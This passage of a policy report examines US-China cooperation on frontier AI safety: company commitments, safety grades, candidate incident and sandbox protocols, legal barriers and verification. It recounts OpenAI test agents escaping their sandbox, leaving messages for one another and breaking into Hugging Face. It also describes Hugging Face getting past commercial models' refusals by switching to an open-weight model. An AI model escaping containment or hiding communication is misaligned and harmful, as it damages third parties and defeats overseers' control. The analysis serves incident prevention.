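Two of these differences would matter a lot in the worked example. A Chinese signatory could test a model, find that it performs like a working virologist and release it without breaking any explicit promise to stop. Singer suggests that Beijing might have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to use AI to boost the economy. The second difference is that the Chinese text mentions open-source releases, which matter more for China's developers, while the Seoul text sets no specific duty for them.

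The Chinese text has more official weight than a comparable promise by American companies because CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. The ministry's backing could make signatories more careful, but it could also mean they answer to the ministry and feel little need to show outsiders their results.

A revised version followed in Shanghai in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association had launched in February as China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CAICT published the new text in Chinese and English. Under it, companies should assess how people could misuse AI in frontier fields and exchange experience of risk assessment with foreign counterparts. The text still sets no threshold for halting. CAICT promised to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing next.

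Moonshot does not appear among the original signatories of either the Seoul or the Chinese commitments, although it may have joined later. Anthropic would probably be asking it for a promise it has never made publicly.

### No company pledge from the 2026 summits

Trump's meetings with Xi in 2026 have not produced a joint company pledge. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that, after the May summit in Beijing, Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as government-to-government. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China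 Tech Competition* says the summit addressed AI only lightly. Nothing announced at the Washington and Shenzhen meetings commits any company, and the Paris call has no known Chinese signatory.

The Seoul text and its Chinese relative therefore remain the best evidence of how developers treat this kind of promise.

### What Chinese developers have published

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, released in July 2026, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the previous year. This measure is generous, since a developer that published results for only one model would count among the five. The Korea Times, which reports the figures, argues that Beijing should demand more of its own industry before helping to set global rules.

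The report also found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had already counted nearly 15 technical papers a month and credited 11 research groups with a substantial share. The growth is good evidence of increasing interest in the subject. It is weaker evidence about whether developers keep their promises, since a university can publish a paper on deceptive models while a company releases a model without testing it.

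SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reached a much lower figure by counting releases instead of companies. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It searched each model's launch notes, technical reports and model card (a document describing the model) for a specific safety result, and did not count general claims that the company had evaluated the model. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results available by launch, The Indian Express reports.

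The record is probably better than that percentage suggests. The period begins three years before the Seoul commitments, and 116 of the models were for research, according to Arab48, an Arabic news site. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If Alibaba published tests for its largest model and then released five smaller versions without separate results, it would get credit for one release in six. SemiAnalysis measured only what outsiders could find and did not produce comparable figures for American developers.

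More troubling, it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of the dangers on which Chinese and American fears overlap most: cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

Some Chinese testing takes place out of public view. CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found high risks in some tests, but it anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company may therefore know that its model did badly while the public can't tell which model it was. China has the necessary expertise. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, in 2025 published its own strategy for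 reducing frontier risks, with results from its evaluations. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, suggested in March 2026 that countries explore ways to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. Such mutual recognition is close to what a shared virology test would require.

### Grades for both countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers from both countries. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven independent experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their marks. The overall score runs from zero to 4.3, the value of an A+.

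| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F |
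| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Much of the difference comes from the top three companies. xAI scores lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba, and the European company Mistral finishes last, although Europe is known for regulating AI. The institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". No company gets better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

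The index probably measures openness better than safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not return the survey meant to fill gaps in the public record, and responding to it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is support for a statement on superintelligence. The reviewers also chose their own weights, so the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is meaningless. These problems are much less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

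### Whether weak compliance is a Chinese problem

Zhipu's promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easy to check. Seventeen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had none, even though it was more open than its Chinese peers and returned the institute's survey. AI Frontiers had already reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but it called compliance "patchy" worldwide. The institute is still urging Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

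*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent. The study found many commitments so vague that readers could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. This is partly because the Seoul text required thresholds but let each company decide how precise to make them.

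The leading American companies have also retreated from the commitment that matters most to the virology protocol. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute asks Anthropic to reverse this change in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Seoul text allows a company to revise its approach if it explains why, so the change may not have technically broken the commitments. Moonshot could still reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would hold back a model for long if OpenAI were about to release one.

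Weak compliance is therefore a general problem, but its form differs by country. Chinese developers have mostly published too little for anyone to judge their compliance. The best American developers have published a good deal, including changes that weakened their promises. Law may explain some of this difference. The institute notes that American companies updated their frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached, while China's binding rules mostly cover services and content. If so, legal requirements might lead Chinese developers to publish more, and American developers might publish less without them.

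A joint protocol could also help address the reason American companies give for weakening their pledges. If Anthropic won't hold a model back alone because a competitor might not do the same, a matching promise from that competitor removes part of the excuse. Moonshot's signature would remove only a small part, since Anthropic's closest competitors are American and would also have to sign.

Anyone drafting such a protocol could learn from Zhipu's missing framework. Outsiders noticed it because the Seoul text specified what the company had to publish and when. They can't judge as confidently whether Alibaba has set a "realistic" baseline for risk, because nobody has defined what that would be.

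## What developers could share safely and lawfully

A promise has to be specific for outsiders to check it, and the more specific a protocol is, the more technical information the companies must exchange to carry it out. Some of that information also makes models better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model towards the kind of answers that people rate highly, which makes it safer but also more useful and easier to sell. Other safety information reveals weaknesses. A full account of how agents escaped from a test environment would help a competitor strengthen its own test environment, but it would also help an attacker find the gaps in the original one.

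Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine how much risk different kinds of safety research carry when the partner is a rival. They consider four dangers. Cooperation could push forward the world's most advanced AI capabilities. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, two countries that jointly estimated how badly AI hackers could damage their digital infrastructure would have to describe that infrastructure to each other. Finally, it could give one side a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

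They then rated four areas of work against each danger:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
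| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation would be easier on protocols and verification research than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols include safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Verification methods confirm a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers need. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in the harder areas or try to measure the benefits of any area. Their ratings are judgements, and none of the authors lists a Chinese institution as an employer, so a Chinese developer might weigh the dangers differently.

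Protocols are the best option because writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know. But once Anthropic and Moonshot began using the virology protocol, every notice would give the recipient new information. If they also shared the test itself, they would be cooperating on evaluations, which carries a higher risk of exposing sensitive knowledge.

Later work has partly filled the gap on benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that labs may hold back for fear of antitrust law. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues could treat an evaluation mainly as a way to measure danger. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face while taking an evaluation, so rules for running tests safely now look more urgent.

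### Five candidate protocols

Developers could share **a common incident-report form**. To write one, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which facts to record and who receives them. Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition could help countries' monitoring systems work together. They also point out that existing public databases rely on news articles, but data on incidents that never became public may be crucial for estimating risk.

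Developers could share a blank incident report form without revealing anything sensitive. A completed form might reveal an unrepaired flaw or the existence of an unreleased model, so different recipients should probably receive different parts of it. Chinese developers would gain more at first, because American companies will tend to see new kinds of failure earlier. American companies would get warnings about Chinese AI agents that might reach their systems. Engineers could draft a form now and include near misses, even if the two governments reserve their own channel for disasters.

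Developers could share rules for isolating AI agents from the outside world during testing. The rules might require a company to block internet access unless the test needs it, give every test run its own login credentials, stop agents from leaving messages for one another, and name a person who must halt the test when an alarm goes off. Such rules are safe to share as long as they specify what the isolation must achieve and leave out the layout of anyone's network.

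Sharing this sort of knowledge has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries stood to benefit from preventing accidental detonations in either, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

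Isolation rules would benefit everyone, including companies that never signed, such as Hugging Face. Developers in both countries have recent mistakes to learn from. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Chinese developers have described agents exploiting network access that someone had left open. The engineering is mostly ordinary computer security, so this protocol is probably the closest to ready.

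**Shared evaluation methods.** The companies would exchange test questions, scoring rules, software and techniques for getting a model to do its best. The techniques are the most likely to help a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use a precise test of biological skill to measure their progress. Its questions may contain expert knowledge that neither government wants to circulate.

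Developers could share less and still get some of the benefit. Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in sharing software for running tests, such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute built. Early experiments suggest that one party can run a test inside a secure computing environment without the other seeing the questions. A third party that both companies trust could keep the virology test's questions and report only the score. The companies could start almost at once with tests of reliability or false statements, but a shared biological test would need much more preparation.

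**Common capability thresholds.** Anthropic and Moonshot could define a common threshold in words, such as the ability of an average working virologist, without showing each other their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols that specify outcomes are less technical and therefore suit cooperation between governments. The disadvantage is that each company would then choose its own test, as with the Seoul commitments.

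The companies can leak little information while choosing the threshold. Later notices reveal more, and the leading company benefits only if the other one also stops at the threshold. The definitions are partly written, since Moonshot could start with thresholds that American companies have published. Agreeing on what happens above the threshold would be harder, and this step also raises the legal difficulties.

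Developers in both countries could promise that their models will not help anyone acquire biological weapons. The promise alone would require no exchange of technical information. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which states promise not to help anyone acquire such weapons. Developers would be adding a promise about what their models do.

Developers could sign the ban now, but it would mean little until they defined "assisting". A model that explains how viruses reproduce does what a textbook does, while one that finds the mistake in a dangerous experiment goes further. Developers would need a test and a threshold to separate the two, which raises the same problems as the previous two protocols. Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, its developer would also have to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or withhold the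 weights if the model still scored too high. Both countries would gain from a working ban, because a terrorist's virus could spread in either of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is an example of what a developer would report on an incident form. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also published a 91-page analysis, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

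OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off so that the scores would reflect what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment, but from 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of solutions to their test tasks, and found login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

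OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it linked the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had already disclosed, told Hugging Face, and began to contain the agents. It made the incident public on 21 July.

There had been warnings for more than two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes on the same package service, asking one another for files, and by 26 May some had got onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI took it offline, reported a flaw to the supplier on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and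 failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Suppose OpenAI and Moonshot had already agreed on a form, and OpenAI had one day to fill it in after identifying its own agents on 20 July.

| Field | OpenAI could send within a day | OpenAI would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents in a hacking test left their sandbox and entered another company's systems | The steps they took |
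| Dates | When the intrusion began and when OpenAI found it | Nothing |
| Models | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off | Their parameters, design and training methods |
| Way out | A service that many test runs shared | The flaw, at least until the supplier has repaired it |
| Victims | Hugging Face, which had already gone public | Other victims' names until they agree, and any user data |
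| Likely motive | The agents were trying to solve the test | The test tasks and the agents' full reasoning |
| Current state | Whether any agents are still active, and what OpenAI has shut down | The layout of its defences |
| Advice | Check whether your agents can leave messages in shared services | Exposed credentials, which only their owners need |

Nearly everything in the middle column would help Moonshot check its own tests, and none of it would help much with building a better model. The most revealing entry is probably the existence of an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI disclosed even that publicly, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agents had broken into Moonshot's systems instead, OpenAI would have had to share much more, including which accounts the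 agents had used, so that Moonshot could lock them out.

Since OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a private notice would have reached Moonshot at most a day earlier. A near-miss report after the 26 May escape or the July crash would have been far more valuable. A two-sentence warning that agents were using a shared package service to talk to one another and reach the internet could have prompted Moonshot to inspect its own package service.

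However, OpenAI might not have sent it. An internal team had seen the agents' messages in May, but according to the company's technical report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the messages' significance in early July. A direct question on the form about whether agents had communicated by an unintended route might have helped, because someone at OpenAI would have had to find out.

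### Defending with a Chinese model

While OpenAI was still unaware of its part in the attack, Hugging Face staff gave the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", the company wrote in a post quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*. Hugging Face then downloaded GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to The Next Web.

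Delangue has a commercial interest in this story because his business depends on open models, but his company gave a specific and plausible reason for the refusals. It also benefited substantially from a Chinese developer's model without telling that developer anything. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face. Open publication can therefore replace some of the exchanges that a protocol would arrange, at least when what needs to be shared is a model.

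David Sacks drew a different lesson, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE (2026)). But removing the limits would also help attackers, who can download GLM 5.2 too. A narrower remedy is to approve incident responders in advance and give them access to models with fewer restrictions. Any protocol that requires safeguards above a capability threshold should include this exception, because otherwise the safest models may be useless to victims in both countries during an emergency.

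### American antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When Amodei called for pacing in September, he asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the labs discuss joint limits on the speed of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A few days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think they needed a waiver (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg).

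The two men can both be right, because Lehane's talks seem to have concerned safety work, whereas Amodei wanted to discuss how fast companies develop and release their products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. Exchanges about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques resemble the sharing of information on cyber threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed it properly. Talks about release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation are riskier, because competition is supposed to determine them.

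Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, meaning that the big labs would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves labs enough room to cooperate and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the antitrust laws do not prohibit it.

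These assurances help, but a cautious lawyer would want them in writing. According to Just Security, general federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors used to provide some reassurance but are no longer in place. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Lawfare discusses legislative and regulatory proposals for safe harbours, which would let companies cooperate in defined ways without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance.

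Agency guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint rests on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit does not prove that an agreement exists, but it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to be nervous about any document in which competitors promise to hold back models.

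Congress could settle part of this with an antitrust exemption. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on an attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable describes the proposal, by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, as narrow. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The last item suggests that the senators had American companies in mind, and it isn't clear that the exemption would protect a conversation with Moonshot. At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over what else should go into the bill, and the exemption's fate was uncertain.

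For the five protocols, antitrust law is mainly a problem where one company promises another that it will not release a product. An incident form and isolation rules do not restrict anyone's sales, and a common test does not either, unless the companies use it to shut out competitors. A shared threshold with a duty to hold back models that exceed it is an agreement about release, despite its good purpose. Anthropic and Moonshot could reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing only on the definition of the threshold and letting each company decide alone what to do with models that exceed it, but they would lose the mutual promise that was meant to reassure them both.

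China's Anti-Monopoly Law creates a similar difficulty because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products. Its exceptions include some agreements in the public interest, and Moonshot would want to know that regulators in Beijing accepted that an agreement on biological safety qualified.

### American export rules

American export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, an engineer who emails unpublished technical information to someone in China may be exporting it. She may also be exporting it if she shows it to a Chinese citizen in California. Whether she needs a licence depends on the information, the recipient and what the recipient will do with it.

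Published information is generally outside these rules. OpenAI needed no licence for Moonshot to read its incident report, because the report was public. Developers can also share isolation rules, threshold definitions and open-source testing software with China by publishing them. Private exchanges are harder to classify. The regulations define controlled technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A test score alone hardly seems to fit that definition, but an unpublished method for getting the best performance out of a model might. Some biological questions could fall under separate controls on knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

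The recipient matters most when it is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need special scrutiny. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. An American company needs a licence to send a listed firm anything that export regulations cover, including information it could freely send to other Chinese companies.

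Since 2022, an exception to US export controls has let companies release some less sensitive technology to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List when developing standards, if they intend to publish the result. Engineers from Anthropic and Zhipu might be able to use it to write isolation rules through a standards body. A private protocol between two companies, or a regular exchange of confidential notices, probably wouldn't qualify.

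Other lists have different effects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list mainly affects defence contracts and does not by itself require an export licence, though American executives might avoid a partnership with Alibaba because they could have to justify it to Congress. The Treasury sanctions on AI start-ups that China complained about this month could be much more restrictive. If they are the usual blocking sanctions, American companies can have almost no dealings with those start-ups without the Treasury's permission.

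A lawful exchange could also become unlawful overnight. Sources told SiliconANGLE that the Commerce Department considered adding several more Chinese AI labs to the Entity List in 2025. The department can act quickly, as it did in June when it issued an order against Anthropic's own models and lifted it about two and a half weeks later. Anthropic would have to check every list on the day it sent Moonshot a notice, and the protocol should specify what happens if a signatory is listed.

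### Chinese rules

Moonshot's lawyers would have to consider several statutes before the company replied. China's data laws require a company to pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The category covers data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked, and officials have not said clearly how it applies to AI safety test results. Regulators eased the rules somewhat in 2024 by saying companies could generally treat data as ordinary unless the authorities had identified it as important. Separate rules apply to personal information, which incident logs often contain.

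The Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Moonshot might therefore ask Anthropic to promise that notices from Moonshot would never reach American investigators. Anthropic couldn't honestly promise that, because an American court can order it to hand them over.

China's state secrets law poses a vaguer risk. The law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. A notice that a model can help with ordinary virology may be safe enough, but one describing an ability of interest to the Chinese military would be dangerous for the sender. An engineer at Moonshot might not know whether the military would be interested in the ability she was reporting.

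The rules on software flaws are much clearer. Since September 2021, nobody in China may pass details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product to a foreign organisation, unless that organisation supplies the product. Suppliers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. If Moonshot's agents had escaped through an American company's package service, Moonshot could have told that company about the flaw, but could not have told Anthropic. If OpenAI told Moonshot about an unrepaired flaw in Moonshot's software, OpenAI would have to assume the Chinese government would soon know. Both sides therefore have good reason to keep unrepaired flaws off a common form, as OpenAI's engineers would want to do anyway.

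China also controls technology exports through a catalogue of banned and restricted items, which includes some AI techniques, such as certain personalised recommendation systems. A company needs a licence from the commerce ministry to transfer a restricted item. The catalogue doesn't appear to cover general isolation rules or threshold definitions. It might cover an unpublished training method, and a cautious company would ask the ministry before sharing one.

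### What could start now

| Protocol | Could proceed today | Would need permission | Unsettled law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report form | Writing and publishing the form; exchanging reports that are already public | Private technical reports to listed firms; reports containing China's "important data" | Whether a short private notice counts as controlled technology or important data |
| Isolation rules | General rules that the companies publish | Detailed descriptions of real test systems | Very little |
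| Evaluation methods | Open-source software; published tests of reliability | Sensitive biological questions; unpublished techniques sent to listed firms | How export and data rules treat the results of a joint test |
| Capability thresholds | A published definition, with each company deciding its own response | Confidential test results, in some cases | Whether a joint duty to hold models back breaks antitrust law |
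| Biological weapons ban | Separate public promises in the same words | Any exchange of dangerous material as evidence | Whether a mutual promise to withhold a model restrains trade |

The first column is an interpretation of the formal rules, and a Chinese developer would probably still want to consult its regulators before appearing alongside an American one. Treasury sanctions could prevent particular firms from taking even these steps.

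Publishing information avoids most of the export problem, which is a reason to start with isolation rules. But companies can't safely publish the reports that would be most useful to a competitor, such as one about a near miss involving a flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI could not have safely published such a report in early July. Legal approval is also a problem for the virology protocol, which gives a company about ten days to tell the other that a model has crossed the threshold, because an export licence or an opinion from the antitrust agencies can take months. Anthropic and Moonshot would need both governments to approve a short list of fields that a notice could contain, with the legal review finished before the first notice was due.

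## Whether each side could check the other

Even with every legal approval, Anthropic and Moonshot would each have only the other's word that it had run the virology test and reported the true score. Either company might release a model early if it suspected the other of doing so, and a promise that nobody can check does little to calm that suspicion. If each company thought the other would discover a breach, it would have a reason to keep its word even when it could gain from an early release.

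### When a developer would comply

Suppose a developer gains g by secretly breaking the protocol and loses L if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is q, cheating brings g − qL on average, while complying brings nothing extra. The developer does at least as well by complying when

q ≥ g / L

In an illustrative case, a developer would gain 10 from cheating and lose 40 if caught, in any common unit. The chance of detection must then be at least 10/40, or 0.25, to deter it. A race can increase the gain, and so the required chance of detection. If the developer thinks its next model could win a whole market, the gain might be 30, and the required chance rises to 0.75. If the gain is 50, even certain detection won't deter it, because the gain exceeds the loss.

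A heavier penalty further reduces how reliable checks must be to deter cheating, but Anthropic has few penalties left to use against Moonshot. Washington already restricts the chips Moonshot can buy, and Anthropic restricts access to its models in China. Expulsion from a protocol would therefore hurt Moonshot less than it would hurt a company on good terms with its partners. Anthropic might lose more from a proven lie, since its American customers and the courts could punish it too.

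The condition leaves out false alarms. If an honest company has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly accused and given the same penalty, it also faces an expected loss. The chance of catching a real breach must then exceed the false alarm rate by g/L, which raises the required chance in the first example from 0.25 to 0.35. Tests that catch many cheats can therefore still weaken a protocol if they often accuse honest companies.

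It also treats the agreement as a single decision. A company that expects years of useful warnings from its partner would lose all of them if caught breaking the agreement, which makes L larger. But one that believes the next six months will decide the race may not care much about later warnings. Detection can also come too late. If Anthropic discovers a breach after Moonshot has published a dangerous model's parameters, ending the agreement would not undo the release.

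### Testing released models

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the developer's help. The US testing centre CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not alter the answers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran its own tests.

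Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai did not necessarily lie, since models often do better on public tests that resemble their training material. A protocol should therefore include questions the developers have never seen. Two of the nine tests in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used such questions.

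CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so Anthropic cannot use it to judge whether GLM-5.2 performs like a working virologist.

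UK AISI and CAISI, two government bodies, put Moonshot's own Kimi K3 through a similar examination, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and scored how far it got towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent for cyberattack ability came from this test. The model never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

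They also told it to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exercise. Concordia AI has since reported that Moonshot curbed offensive cyber uses of Kimi, and outsiders could repeat the tests to see how well this worked.

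These tests make it fairly risky for Moonshot to report a false score for a model it is about to publish. But results can vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the browser test in CAISI's July assessment and 24 per cent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. A protocol with a threshold of 23 per cent would have cleared the model on one result and stopped it on the other. Anthropic and Moonshot would have to agree on the exact set-up and a margin of error, or they could accuse each other of misreporting because of noise in the results.

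The two sides could also deal with late detection by copying the way Moonshot released Kimi K3. The company launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still, at least in principle, have withheld the parameters. A protocol could require a similar interval between launch and the publication of parameters for every open-weight model. The interval would have to be longer for biological tests, which need more specialised testers.

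### Closed models and hidden training

Chinese testers have no comparable way to check closed American models. For the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran American models with some safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The developer has to grant this kind of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both bodies, under which CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

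No Chinese institute is known to have such an agreement with an American developer. Moonshot could read CAISI's published results but would have reason to doubt its neutrality. The centre's 2025 report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content. If political priorities can affect which results appear, a Chinese company might wonder whether CAISI would publish an embarrassing result about Claude.

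American developers can therefore check released Chinese models much better than Chinese developers can check released American ones. But neither side can learn much from a finished model about how its developer trained it. Nor can either side tell from the model whether agents escaped during training, whether the developer ran the virology test before release, or whether the developer has a stronger model that it uses only internally.

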